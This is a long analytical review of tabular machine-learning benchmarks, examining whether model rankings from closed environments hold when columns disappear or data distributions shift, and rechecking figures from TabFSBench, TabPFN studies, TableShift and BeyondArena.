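Both papers define the gap as a relative change, but the newer paper's results report it as a difference in scores. ModernNCA's two-class accuracy falls from 0.869 to 0.708 at a 20% shift, and the paper lists the gap as −0.161. A relative loss of 16.1% would leave an accuracy of 0.729.

The 16.1% is also ModernNCA's relative loss in *TabFSBench*. For all four models that appear in both papers, the relative change in *TabFSBench* matches the absolute difference in the later paper. Cheng and colleagues probably reused the old gaps and subtracted them directly from the closed scores instead of reducing the scores by those percentages. If so, only the results for RandomForest, RealMLP and TabPFN v2 are new evidence about what happens when columns disappear.

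One of the published scores supports this explanation. On tasks with three or four classes, TabPFN v2 has a published average accuracy of 0.117 with every column removed, when it can give only one answer for each dataset. That is too low for an average over the four datasets. Any constant answer is right about a third of the time on Iris, which has equal numbers of three species, and at least about a fifth of the time on penguins, where the rarest species makes up about a fifth of the rows. Even if TabPFN v2 were wrong on every row of the other two datasets, the average would be about 0.13. Multiplying gives 0.29, which is possible.

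If all seven gaps are relative, every shifted accuracy in the first table is too low. This mistake doesn't change the order of the models at any of the four levels, so the two-class coefficients stay the same.

It is also unclear which rows TabPFN v2 saw. Cheng and colleagues give its limit as fewer than 10,000 rows, and the electricity, MiniBooNE and jannis datasets are several times larger. They describe drawing smaller samples from large datasets for their tests of distribution shift, but not for their tests of missing columns. The row limit could explain why TabPFN v2 has the lowest closed accuracy of the seven models on tasks with three or four classes (0.709), although the paper offers no explanation.

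### CatBoost and the MLP in regression

At a 60% shift, *TabFSBench* ranks CatBoost first in regression and the MLP tenth. In the newer averages, the MLP has the lowest RMSE of the seven models (1.125) and CatBoost the highest (1.818). Multiplying the gaps moves CatBoost only from seventh to sixth, so the arithmetic above doesn't explain why the two sets of results conflict.

The errors in the closed environment are a more likely cause. The MLP's error is 0.997, only 11% higher than CatBoost's 0.902, but the gaps imply a much larger difference. Two models that predict a sensible constant when every column is missing should end with about the same error. CatBoost's error rises by 167% by that point and the MLP's by 25%, so the MLP's error should have started at roughly 2.67 / 1.25 = 2.1 times CatBoost's.

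In the published averages, CatBoost instead finishes at 2.571 and the MLP at 1.247. On a single dataset, that would require CatBoost to predict a value at least 1.8 standard deviations from the target's mean for a row of average values. If CatBoost starts with an error of 1 and the MLP with 2.1, the same gaps give errors of about 1.9 and 2.4 at a 60% shift, which puts CatBoost ahead, as in the benchmark's ranking.

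This reconstruction uses averages over four datasets, so an error in the closed scores is likely but not proven. Results for single datasets under feature shift would show whether there is one, but Cheng and colleagues don't give any. They also don't explain how errors in laptop prices and bicycle rentals could average less than 1. Averages that low suggest some unstated rescaling.

The negative regression coefficients are therefore poor evidence that the closed-environment ranking reverses under feature shift. TabPFN v2's apparent steadiness in regression is doubtful for the same reason. Its closed-environment error is close to CatBoost's, but rises by only 0.389 when all the columns are removed, compared with 1.669 for CatBoost.

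### RandomForest's impossible rank

Cheng and colleagues also report each model's average rank under feature shift. RandomForest comes first with 1.78, far ahead of second-placed RealMLP. Allowing for rounding, all seven averages are multiples of 1/18, which fits an average over three task types at six shift levels, including 0% and 100%. The detailed scores cover exactly those 18 cases, so readers can recalculate the ranks.

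| Model | Published average rank | Recalculated average rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RandomForest | 1.78 | 5.11 |
| RealMLP | 3.83 | 5.33 |
| CatBoost | 3.89 | 2.69 |
| MLP | 4.00 | 2.89 |
| TabPFN v2 | 4.06 | 4.11 |
| XGBoost | 4.89 | 4.11 |
| ModernNCA | 5.50 | 3.75 |

RandomForest's best rank is third, which it reaches only once, in regression with all columns present. It never ranks above fourth when any are removed, so its average rank cannot be 1.78. The recalculated column uses the doubtful regression scores, so it shows that the two sets of results conflict but is not a reliable ranking.

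Cheng and colleagues use the summary to recommend tree-based models in open environments, "particularly CatBoost and RandomForest". They average the feature-shift rank with ranks for three other challenges: unfamiliar classes, distribution shift, and a change in the measure of success. CatBoost stays first overall with either the published or the recalculated feature-shift rank. Even the published figures don't justify singling out RandomForest, because its overall average of 3.93 is worse than TabPFN v2's 3.53. With the recalculated rank, RandomForest's average would be 4.77.

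### TabPFN v2.5

*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2.5 in Open Environments*, which studies the next version, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Its abstract reuses much of the wording of the earlier paper's abstract, so the changes are easy to see.

| | Abstract on v2 | Abstract on v2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main weakness | Open environments in general | "Data-fitting scenarios" |
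| Suitable tasks | Small, covariate-shifted, class-balanced | Covariate-shifted, class-imbalanced, "prior-driven" |
| Tree-based models | Still the best general choice | No verdict |
| Proposed remedy | Modules that work with many models | Modules made for TabPFN v2.5, and synthetic training data that reflect open environments |

(Under covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the target does not.)

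The most direct change is in the advice on class balance. TabPFN v2 favoured the more common class, and Cheng and colleagues recommended it only where classes were about equally frequent. The newer abstract recommends v2.5 for imbalanced classes. It doesn't define "prior-driven", which presumably refers to tasks where the assumptions from pretraining matter more than fitting the new table closely.

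None of this shows how well v2.5 copes with missing columns. The abstract doesn't mention them or give any scores, and the recommendation of synthetic data from open environments is compatible with either a good or a bad result.

### Disturbed test rows in microbiome data

*Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts* (Perciballi, Fall and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an independent test. It alters the rows to be predicted but not the labelled rows. In its tables, each row is a person, each column is a species of gut bacteria, and each entry is that species' share of the sample. The task is to tell patients from healthy people.

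The benchmark has six datasets on cirrhosis, inflammatory bowel disease, obesity and type 2 diabetes. They are small and wide, with 54 to 344 people and 381 to 572 species. Perciballi and colleagues test six foundation models alongside classical ones, and disturb the test rows in three ways:

- *Feature removal* takes out the most abundant of the unprotected species, up to half of all columns.
- *Zero inflation* turns small shares into zeros, until up to 99% of the entries are zero. This imitates a measurement that misses rare species.
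- *Zero imputation* does the opposite. It replaces zeros with non-zero values that other people have for the same species, as if a more sensitive test had picked up bacteria that were previously invisible.

After each change, they rescale every row so that its shares again add up to 1, so removing a column changes the values in the others. If a removed species made up 40% of a sample, another species' share rises from 6% to 10% even though its actual amount is the same. Feature removal here therefore combines feature decrement with distribution shift, unlike mean imputation in TabFSBench, which leaves the other columns unchanged.

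The protected species are the ones that best separate patients from healthy people. To choose them, the team ranks the columns by a statistical test and removes them one by one from the top until a random forest's ROC-AUC has fallen by more than 0.03. The team counts the removed columns as informative and excludes them from the later disturbances.

Perciballi and colleagues find that all three disturbances still lower performance across the datasets, and that zero imputation lowers it the most. They conclude that keeping the informative columns intact is not enough, because changing a row's overall structure can also cause a model to make errors.

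The selection rule may provide a simpler explanation for part of the performance loss. A random forest can lose nearly all the protected columns and still come within 0.03 of its original ROC-AUC, so the columns labelled uninformative must together contain much of the same information. A model that relied on many species could lose useful signal when some of the columns labelled uninformative are removed, even if the best individual columns remain.

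Zero inflation hurts the foundation models more than it hurts a random forest. But on the classification tasks in the TabPFN v2 study, RandomForest loses more accuracy than TabPFN v2 at every level of missing data from 20% to 80%. The two tests use different data and models, and they also give the models different inputs, with many extra zeros in the first and training means in the second. A foundation model's ranking under one kind of missing data may not hold under another.

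These findings compare how much performance models lose under feature shift. They are relevant to whether models that perform well in closed environments lose more, but they don't include a correlation between model rankings in closed environments and rankings under shift.

### Extra columns are a different test

*Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (Hu and Ghelichi, 2026) reports that TabPFN is "highly robust" to poor data. The study adds columns to both the labelled rows and the test rows, so the environment is still closed and the result is not evidence about feature shift.

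Hu and Ghelichi generate artificial two-class data in which only two columns help to predict the target. In the basic version, with 1,500 labelled rows and six columns of random noise, TabPFN has a ROC-AUC of 0.974. They then vary one thing at a time:

- They raise the total number of columns from 4 to 512 by adding random ones. The ROC-AUC stays high and stable.
- In a table of 512 columns, they replace up to 128 random ones with columns derived from the two useful ones by non-linear formulas. The ROC-AUC again stays high.
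- They increase the number of rows from 1,500 to 12,000.
- They give up to 35% of the rows the wrong label.

In the basic version, the network's early layers attend mostly to the label, the middle layers spread attention over the columns, and the last layer concentrates on the two useful ones. Those two columns still receive the most attention as the number of random columns grows.

This shows that TabPFN can find the useful columns among hundreds of useless ones, which is a different ability from predicting without a useful column. When all the other columns are random noise, no model could replace a lost column. A fairer test would use the version with derived columns, remove the two original columns from the test rows but not from the labelled rows, and check whether TabPFN switches to the derived ones. None of the four experiments does this. Hu and Ghelichi also compare TabPFN only with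 itself, so their results cannot show whether any ranking of models persists.

### Models without a feature-decrement test

For TabPFN, published scores at successive levels of feature decrement cover the first two versions. No such scores seem to be public for TabPFN v2.5, or for several other tabular foundation models:

- TabICL, which processes columns and rows in separate stages so that it can handle larger tables;
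- TabDPT, which trains on real tables and retrieves similar rows as context;
- ConTextTab, which also uses the meaning of column names;
- TabFlex and TabPFN-Wide, which extend the approach to larger or wider tables;
- Orion-MSP, which processes columns at several scales and limits which parts of the table attend to one another.

The microbiome benchmark fills part of this gap for the foundation models it includes, but it covers only one kind of data and does not remove the most informative columns. A failed sensor or a missed stress test can remove the column a model relies on most. The newer models have been ranked in closed environments, but no published ranking covers them under feature shift.

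## Why do some leading models lose most when columns disappear?

A model's score falls for two reasons when a column disappears. The column may have held information about the target that no other column contains, which no model can make up for. The model also depends on it, because it still applies the weights or thresholds it learned for that column even though every row now has the same filled-in value.

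Retraining separates them:

closed − shifted = (closed − retrained) + (retrained − shifted)

Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.90 with all columns and 0.70 with one of them filled in. If it is retrained without that column, it reaches 0.85. Lost information then accounts for 0.05 of the 0.20 drop, and the model's dependence on the column accounts for 0.15. This split is an estimate, because another kind of model might get more out of the remaining columns.

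In *TabFSBench*, Cheng and colleagues make this comparison by training models directly on the reduced tables and treating their scores as an upper bound for models trained on all columns. The models trained on all columns consistently fall short of that bound, so part of their loss comes from dependence on the missing columns. They don't say in the discussion how large the shortfall is or which models have the largest one.

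### How much of the loss is avoidable

Scores on single datasets allow a rough estimate of how much of a model's loss comes from its dependence on the missing column rather than from lost information. Every model receives the same filled table, so any score one model reaches is possible with the remaining columns. On heart, removing the column most correlated with the target lowers CatBoost's score from 0.879 to 0.663, while TabR still reaches 0.853. Lost information can therefore explain at most 0.026 of CatBoost's 0.216 loss, and the other 0.190 comes from its dependence on that column.

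The next table gives the ROC-AUC on electricity with one column missing. The headings show that column's correlation with the target. (The benchmark's accuracy table for this test repeats the ROC-AUC figures, so it adds nothing.)

| Model | All columns | Without −0.006 | Without −0.048 | Without 0.334 | Without 0.379 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModernNCA | 0.985 | 0.764 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.498 |
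| CatBoost | 0.953 | 0.840 | 0.925 | 0.947 | 0.571 |
| TabR | 0.940 | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.864 | 0.552 |
| XGBoost | 0.913 | 0.818 | 0.906 | 0.911 | 0.480 |
| MLP | 0.863 | 0.844 | 0.852 | 0.834 | 0.665 |
| TabCaps | 0.843 | 0.830 | 0.835 | 0.823 | 0.700 |
| NODE | 0.729 | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.726 | 0.687 |

Without the most correlated column, the neural network TabCaps has the best score (0.700), excluding TabLLM and UniPredict, which have impossible scores elsewhere. XGBoost was seven points ahead of TabCaps with all columns present, but drops to 0.480, slightly worse than random guessing. Since TabCaps can still score 0.700 from the remaining columns, at least 0.220 of XGBoost's loss of 0.433 comes from its dependence on the missing column, not from lost information. For ModernNCA, the figure is at least 0.202 out of 0.487. The rest of each loss could come from either cause.

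In ordinary training, every row is complete, so a model improves its score by relying on a strong column as heavily as the data justify. XGBoost seems to rely mostly on one column here. It loses almost no performance without the second most correlated column and nearly all of it without the most correlated one. The MLP loses some performance in both cases, which suggests that it relies on more columns.

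### What a column's correlation predicts

The second main observation in *TabFSBench* is that performance loss grows roughly linearly with the importance of the missing columns. When Cheng and colleagues remove one column at a time, the average score across all models falls more for columns that are more strongly correlated with the target. When they remove several, the summed correlations and the loss have a correlation coefficient of 0.74, so a straight line accounts for about 55% of the variation in losses.

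Some of that relationship is bound to appear because columns are removed one after another, and each removal raises the summed correlation and usually the loss. Even a fairly poor measure of importance could therefore produce a positive coefficient.

Removing weak columns sometimes helps, because the model was using columns that added mostly noise. On the credit dataset, CatBoost's accuracy rises from 0.775 to 0.793 when the seven least correlated of the twenty columns are missing. The gain is small for a dataset of 1,000 rows, but Cheng and colleagues see similar improvements elsewhere and link them to earlier findings that uninformative columns can hurt a model.

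The electricity column with a correlation of −0.006 is an exception to the trend. Removing it causes the second-largest average loss of the eight, larger than the loss from removing the column with a correlation of 0.334.

A column has the same correlation with the target whichever model uses it. That correlation can help predict the average loss, but it cannot explain why ModernNCA loses 0.487 without the strongest electricity column and NODE loses only 0.042. The difference depends on what each model does with the filled-in value. Cheng and colleagues measure scores but don't examine how the trained models work internally, so the explanations below are conjectures that the scores support to varying degrees.

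### Boosted trees

Suppose a tree splits patients at a maximum heart rate of 120 and the training mean is 137. If the column is missing and the mean replaces its values, every patient goes down the upper branch. The lower branch and its later splits go unused, and the upper branch receives patients unlike those it was fitted to. A boosted model may repeat this in hundreds of trees, and since each one sends every patient the same way, the errors can add up instead of cancelling out.

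XGBoost's results on credit fit this explanation. Its accuracy is 0.448 with the six most correlated columns missing, but 0.723 with every column missing, when it makes the same prediction for every applicant. With the six columns missing, it still ranks applicants slightly better than chance, with a ROC-AUC of 0.567. LightGBM has almost the same ROC-AUC (0.564) but an accuracy of 0.703.

XGBoost and LightGBM therefore rank the applicants about equally well. XGBoost's predictions have probably shifted together, putting many good applicants on the wrong side of the cut-off between the classes. Choosing a new cut-off might correct many of these errors. LightGBM's result also shows that boosted trees don't have to fail this way.

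CatBoost's design may explain why it often loses less performance than XGBoost when columns are missing. By default, its trees apply the same test at every branch of a level. A missing column therefore disables the levels that use it, but every row still goes through all the other tests. In an XGBoost tree, a missing column near the top can keep rows from reaching many splits on other columns. *TabFSBench* doesn't test this explanation, and CatBoost's collapse on the heart dataset shows that any protection is limited.

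### Nearest-neighbour networks

For TabR and ModernNCA, filling in a missing column with its mean moves the row closer to training rows with average values in that column. If the column strongly affects distance, the model retrieves the wrong neighbours, and their targets predict the row's target poorly even though the other columns are intact.

The electricity column with a correlation of −0.048 fits this account. Without it, ModernNCA loses 0.104 and TabR 0.088, compared with 0.028 for CatBoost, 0.011 for the MLP and 0.007 for XGBoost. The column evidently matters more for finding neighbours than for the other models' predictions.

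These models may rely on a column that helps to place each row in time. Each row covers half an hour, and the target is whether the price is above or below its average over the previous day, so neighbouring half-hours will often have the same answer. If the training and test rows are mixed in time, a model could do very well by finding the half-hours just before and after the one it has to predict. It would then need that column, even if the column had almost no linear correlation with the target. The benchmark's results identify the columns only by number, so this is a guess.

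When columns carry overlapping information, a row can keep roughly the same neighbours after losing one column. That may be why TabR stays ahead on the heart dataset.

### Neural networks and the filling value

Replacing a value near the mean with the mean changes an MLP's weighted sums only slightly, so a smooth network's prediction also changes little. In a tree, the same small change can send the row down another branch. This would explain why the MLP often loses less than the boosted trees under mean imputation.

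If so, the advantage should shrink when the filled-in value is less typical. *TabFSBench* also includes random values in its comparison of filling methods on the heart dataset. These are the accuracies with half the columns missing.

| Model | Model's usual method | Mean | Random value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CatBoost | 0.733 | 0.747 | 0.702 |
| XGBoost | 0.673 | 0.720 | 0.681 |
| MLP | 0.639 | 0.803 | 0.585 |
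| TabPFN | 0.741 | 0.803 | 0.698 |

CatBoost usually treats a missing value as the column's minimum, XGBoost sends the row down the left branch, and most neural networks receive a zero. A zero can be far from anything in the training data, as with an age of 0. The MLP is almost six points ahead of CatBoost under mean imputation, but more than nine points behind when each model uses its usual method and almost twelve behind with random values. Its apparent steadiness therefore depends heavily on the mean being a mild replacement.

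A tabular foundation model reads the labelled rows at prediction time, so the user can delete the missing column from those rows too. The model then predicts from two tables with the same columns, much as if it had been retrained, and its dependence on that column should largely disappear. TabFSBench instead keeps the labelled rows complete and fills in the missing column in the test rows.

Newer foundation models also differ in how they treat empty cells. According to Mindful Modeler's *How TabICL and TabPFN handle missing values*, TabICLv2 replaces missing numbers with the mean and puts missing categories in a separate category. TabPFN-3 also fills in the mean, but adds a marker showing that the value was missing. Mindful Modeler guesses that TabPFN-3's pretraining included missing values, but has seen no benchmark results for the marker. A test that fills in missing values before running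 the model would never activate the marker.

### Language models

Leaving columns out of the text helps Llama3-8B on the heart dataset, but may not help on other tables, because a shorter or altered prompt can also cause problems.

On the electricity dataset, Llama3-8B has a ROC-AUC of 0.804 with all columns and between 0.500 and 0.503 with any single column missing. Lost information cannot explain this drop, because it is nearly the same whichever column is removed. Either the fine-tuned model is very sensitive to a change in the prompt, or something went wrong in the evaluation.

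In the credit results, Llama3-8B's accuracy averages 0.674 over the twenty cases with one column missing. The random scenario covers the same twenty cases at its lowest shift level, but there the average is 0.732. For XGBoost, the two figures agree to within 0.002. Llama3-8B's discrepancy is another reason to treat the benchmark's language-model scores as weak evidence for or against the advantage of leaving columns out.

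### Models with little to lose

A model that barely uses its columns loses little performance when they disappear. This is enough to explain NODE's small loss on electricity, where its ROC-AUC is only 0.729 with every column present. TabTransformer is a more extreme case, with an accuracy of 0.522 on heart before any column disappears.

Models that lead in closed environments make more use of their columns, so they have more information to lose and more opportunity to become dependent on particular columns. The share of the loss due to this dependence varies with the model's design, how much information the columns share, and the rule for filling in missing columns. Scores from closed environments don't measure any of these factors.

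### A better value to fill in

*Fully Test-Time Adaptation for Feature Decrement in Tabular Data* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, 2025) aims to reduce the loss without retraining. It assumes that the user has a trained model and the test data but no longer has the training data.

LLM-IMPUTE gives a language model a description of the task and the columns. The language model assesses how each column relates to the task, proposes a realistic range, and chooses one value from it. This takes one request per dataset, so every row gets the same value in a missing column. LLM-IMPUTE therefore cannot restore information about individual rows and can only help by filling in a value that misleads the predictor less.

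Cheng and colleagues test 11 models on nine datasets and report an average improvement of about 5%. Accuracy improves in 49 of the 55 combinations of model and classification dataset, but the gains vary widely by dataset. They average 10.9% on Iris, 7.0% on credit and 4.9% on heart, while the average change is slightly negative on electricity and eye_movements. Iris, which has only 150 flowers, accounts for almost half of the total gain in accuracy.

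The individual results vary just as much. The MLP gains 12.7% on heart and CatBoost 0.8%, while TabR loses 12.4% on electricity. The guessed value may have caused TabR to retrieve the wrong neighbours, which would explain the loss.

The comparison leaves out mean imputation. Cheng and colleagues test the models' usual methods and find them little better than random values. That comparison suits a setting without training data, but a developer could save the training means with the model, since there is only one number per column. On the heart dataset, these means help the MLP far more than zeros do. A language model's guesses would be worth using only if they worked better than the means.

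*TabFSBench* tests two systems, CAAFE and OcTree, that have a language model write rules for computing a missing column from the others. These rules could, in principle, recover information about individual rows. When the column most correlated with the target is missing, TabPFN reaches 0.868 with CAAFE and 0.872 with OcTree, compared with 0.817 with mean imputation. CatBoost hardly improves.

However, TabPFN still reaches 0.865 and 0.857 with every column missing, when the filling rules have no data to use. Either information leaked into the test or the figures contain an error, so these figures don't show how much a better filling rule can recover.

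### Training with columns hidden

Another approach is to hide columns during training, so that the model learns to predict without them. Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt (2024) tested this with XGBoost in *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling*, before TabFSBench existed. They compared it with their own model, TabuLa-8B, a version of Llama 3-8B fine-tuned on about four million tables. TabuLa-8B predicts on a new table from up to 32 labelled rows, or from none, without further training.

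The test covers 32 datasets. For each one, Gardner and colleagues train an XGBoost model and use it to rank the columns by importance, then remove between one and five columns, starting with either the most or the least important. TabuLa-8B predicts from the remaining columns. For comparison, they train more XGBoost models on data with randomly hidden values, so that these models can learn which branch to use when a value is missing.

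(The paper gives the hidden share as 1/*k* when *k* columns will be missing. Taken literally, that would hide the entire table for *k* = 1, so it is probably a slip.)

As columns are removed, TabuLa-8B's accuracy falls at a similar rate to XGBoost's, or more slowly. But with more than eight labelled rows, removing unimportant columns raises its accuracy. Gardner and colleagues conclude that their model is not brittle when columns are missing.

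Two details of the design favour TabuLa-8B. The ranking comes from an XGBoost model, so the test removes the columns that XGBoost is likely to need most. XGBoost also starts from a higher accuracy because it trains on the full training data, so an equal fall in points is a smaller relative loss for XGBoost. The experiment still shows that a language model's accuracy can fall gradually as columns disappear, even without special training for the table. But without an XGBoost model trained on complete data to compare under the same removals, we can't tell how much hiding values during training helped XGBoost.

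The Augmented-Training LLM (ATLLM) from Cheng and colleagues applies the idea to a language model. They designed it for tables such as jannis, whose anonymous column names carry no meaning that LLM-IMPUTE can use. They keep the original training rows, add copies with some columns removed, and turn every row into a list of column names and values. Then they fine-tune Llama3-8B on these lists for 30 passes. At test time, a missing column is left out of the list, as in many of the training examples.

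Cheng and colleagues report that ATLLM improves on existing approaches by 3% in classification accuracy and 5% in regression error. It beats every comparison model when many columns are missing. TabPFN v2 performs very well when few columns are missing but loses much more performance as more go missing.

This supports the idea that dependence comes partly from training. But ATLLM trained on conditions that closely matched the test, and the other models did not. It would be fairer to compare it with tree models and ordinary networks trained on the same shortened rows.

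### Does such training lower the closed score?

Gardner and colleagues remark that training XGBoost to handle missing columns slightly lowers its accuracy, because the model gets less information, but their experiment doesn't measure this loss. By contrast, Cheng and colleagues find that ATLLM also does better than the plain language model when no columns are missing. They suggest that the extra training improves its understanding of the task.

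A simpler explanation is that ATLLM trains on more examples. It gets the original rows plus the shortened copies, so it makes more updates in the same number of passes. A plain Llama3-8B with an equal number of updates might improve just as much.

In principle, hiding columns does not have to reduce accuracy. A model that can detect which values are missing could learn one rule for complete rows and other rules for incomplete ones. Under mean imputation without a marker for missing values, it cannot distinguish a measured heart rate of 137 from a filled-in one, so it has to compromise between those rules.

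Limited data can also force a compromise. Heart has only 918 patients but 2,048 possible sets of available columns, counting the empty set. A model has to share what it learns across these sets, which could improve or worsen its predictions on complete rows.

To measure how much training with hidden columns lowers a model's closed score, researchers would have to train each kind of model with and without hidden columns, for the same number of updates, and compare the closed scores. Neither paper does this. If the drop turned out to be small, two versions of a model could have nearly the same closed score but very different shifted scores, and the closed ranking could not be used to distinguish them.

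## Does the closed ranking carry over when the columns stay but the data change?

The expectation that a good closed score carries over to harder conditions is older than TabFSBench and comes from research on distribution shift, where the columns stay the same but the test rows come from another place, period or population. Researchers have tested far more models and datasets under distribution shift than under feature shift, so the distribution-shift results give a better idea of how often a closed ranking persists and what disrupts it.

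### A straight line in image classification

The best-known result concerns images. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on images from one source, then tested each on new images from that source (closed accuracy) and on images from a different source (accuracy under shift). They plotted each model as a point, with one accuracy on each axis. Their experiments cover more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks.

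On most of the shifts, the points lie very close to a straight line. One test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.2, a later collection made in nearly the same way. The line accounts for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models. Another test uses satellite images, where the shifted images come from later years and the score is the accuracy on the worst-performing world region. There the line accounts for 98.4% of the variation among 162 models.

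Miller and colleagues get such a close fit by stretching both axes near 0% and 100%. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so the step from 84% to 97.7% is as long as the step from 50% to 84%. The stretching doesn't change the order of the models. If every point lay exactly on a rising line, the ranking under shift would match the closed ranking, even if every model had lost accuracy.

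But a close linear fit, like a high rank correlation, is weak evidence that the best few models keep their order. If accuracies range from 30% to 95%, a line can fit almost perfectly even when the top five models change order.

Miller and colleagues also describe cases where the line doesn't hold. In Camelyon17, models detect tumours in tissue images, and the shifted images come from a hospital that is absent from the training data. Models with 95% closed accuracy score anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs doesn't remove this spread. The line also doesn't hold when random (Gaussian) noise is added to the CIFAR-10 test images, and it is less regular for one version of a wildlife dataset. Miller and colleagues use a simple Gaussian model to suggest that whether the line holds depends partly on how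 the shift changes the covariance of the data.

### The same plot for tables

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) looked for the line in tabular data in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. TableShift has 15 two-class tasks in which the shifted rows come from a different group, such as other schools, another region of the United States or households at another poverty level. They tested 19 methods, including the three boosted-tree programs from TabFSBench, a plain MLP, and networks such as SAINT, NODE and FT-Transformer.

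Across all tasks and methods, closed accuracy and accuracy under shift have a correlation of 0.81, though this could partly be because some tasks are easier than others in both settings. The loss in accuracy varies a lot between tasks. The better of a tuned XGBoost and a tuned LightGBM loses 1.25 points when predicting incomes in another region and 34.5 points when predicting whether pupils at another school will answer their next question correctly. The median loss over the 15 tasks is 5.1 points. Gardner and colleagues only accepted tasks on which strong models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy, so these figures exclude harmless shifts.

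Closed accuracy and the change in class shares together explain 99% of the variation in accuracy under shift. Class shares matter because overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class, weighted by each class's share of the data. Here is an invented example with two models that predict whether borrowers will repay a loan.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct on borrowers who repay | 90% | 80% |
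| Correct on borrowers who default | 50% | 70% |
| Accuracy if 80% repay | 82% | 78% |
| Accuracy if 40% repay | 66% | 74% |

Neither model has become less accurate on either kind of borrower, but A's overall accuracy has fallen by 16 points and is now below B's. A change in class shares can therefore reverse a ranking by accuracy even when each model's accuracy within each class stays the same. ROC-AUC would not change in this example because it compares pairs of borrowers, one from each class.

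Some of the 19 methods aim to narrow the gap. Distributionally robust optimization, for instance, trains a model for the worst case among data distributions close to that of the training data. Gardner and colleagues find that these methods can narrow the gap but lose closed accuracy in doing so, and that no method consistently beats the ordinary baselines. Similarly, NODE and TabTransformer had small gaps but low closed scores in TabFSBench.

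### When the relation to the target changes

A distribution shift can change the inputs, their relation to the target, or both. The inputs change if a lender starts getting applications from younger people. If a recession makes applicants with the same income and debts default twice as often, the relation to the target changes. Even a model that had learned the old relation perfectly will then be wrong.

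Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used their testbed WhyShift to separate changes in the inputs from changes in the relation between inputs and target. They trained about 86,000 model configurations on five tabular datasets and found that changes in the relation were the most common kind of shift. Performance on the original data tracked performance on the shifted data reasonably well where mainly the inputs changed, but not where the relation changed strongly. It makes sense that the closed ranking is less informative in the second case, since learning the old relation more precisely helps little once that relation no longer applies.

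In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models trained on all columns with models trained only on columns that plausibly cause the target. On all 16 tabular tasks, the models with all columns were more accurate both inside and outside the training domain. The causal models also did not less accuracy when the domain changed. Choosing between the two sets of columns by closed score would therefore have selected the more accurate set for the new domain on every task. But every model still had all of its own columns at test time, so the result doesn't show what happens when one of them disappears.

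Time can also change the ranking. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2025) splits eight industrial datasets by date, so that models predict later rows from earlier ones. The models ranked differently than they did under random splits. Boosted trees and fairly simple MLP-like networks did best, while more elaborate networks that had done well on older benchmarks lost their advantage. A random split can help a model that finds training rows from nearly the same moment as the test row, as ModernNCA may have done on the electricity dataset.

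### BeyondArena's three kinds of split

*Beyond IID* (Purucker et al., 2026) introduces BeyondArena, a benchmark that covers many more datasets. The team chose 142 datasets from 1,128 candidates. In 103, the test rows are a random sample, as in a closed environment. Another 21 have temporal splits, in which all test rows are later than the training rows. The remaining 18 have grouped splits, which keep all rows from one source on the same side of the train-test split. If the groups are hospitals, for example, every test patient comes from a hospital that is absent from the training data.

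Purucker and colleagues compare 11 models. They use three tabular foundation models (TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT) with their default settings. For the other eight, they also try 25 random configurations and combine the results into an ensemble. They rate the models with Elo scores, which are based on how often each model beats each of the others, and fix XGBoost with default settings at 1000. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

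Over all 142 datasets, a tuned and ensembled RealMLP has the highest score (1283), followed by TabPFN-2.6 (1224), the MLP-based TabM (1212), CatBoost (1208) and TabICLv2 (1205). However, the leader depends on the kind of split. The next table shows the model with the best average rank for each kind, and the share of pairs of entries whose difference is statistically significant.

| Split | Datasets | Best average rank | Significant pairs |
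| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 103 | TabICLv2, default settings | 75.5% |
| Temporal | 21 | RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | 43.9% |
| Grouped | 18 | RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | 5.1% |

The closed leader appears to lose first place under both kinds of shift, but the ranking on grouped data is very uncertain, with only 18 of 351 pairs clearly ordered. The three rows also cover different datasets, so the change of leader may not be due to the split.

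The top-ranked model can change even without a shift. BeyondArena includes 49 datasets from TabArena, an older benchmark with random splits, and 20 new ones that would also have met TabArena's requirements. The foundation models dominate on the 49, but RealMLP outperforms them on the 20. Purucker and colleagues attribute this to the new datasets often being larger, having more columns, and including columns with many categories.

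### How much of the change is due to size

Foundation models do badly on very large tables, and 57% of the temporal datasets have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others. To separate the effect of table size from that of temporal data, Purucker and colleagues fit a regression that predicts the best foundation model's rank on each dataset from eight dataset properties. They rank 28 entries, with 1 as the best. For this analysis, they add TabPFN-3 and leave out models that could not run on a dataset.

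| Property | Places lost, considered alone | Places lost, other properties held constant | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temporal split | 3.8 | 0.2 | −2.8 to 3.1 |
| Grouped split | 6.4 | 5.9 | 3.2 to 8.7 |
| Over 100,000 training rows | 9.3 | 8.0 | 4.7 to 11.3 |

After controlling for dataset size, a temporal split has almost no measurable effect on the rank of the best foundation model. The interval is wide enough to include a loss of three places, so an effect is possible, but BeyondArena provides no good evidence that a temporal split alone moves the closed leader out of first place. With grouped splits, the loss in rank hardly changes when size is held constant, and it is still 5.6 places on datasets with at most 100,000 rows.

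Purucker and colleagues test the closed ranking more directly than these comparisons between model families do, by scoring the same six models on two datasets with both a random and a grouped split. They measure agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of entries in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It is 0.60 on musk, where the task is to recognise musk molecules, and 0.49 on a dataset of running times for logic-solving programs. If there were no ties, about 80% of the pairs would keep their order on the first dataset and 75% on the second.

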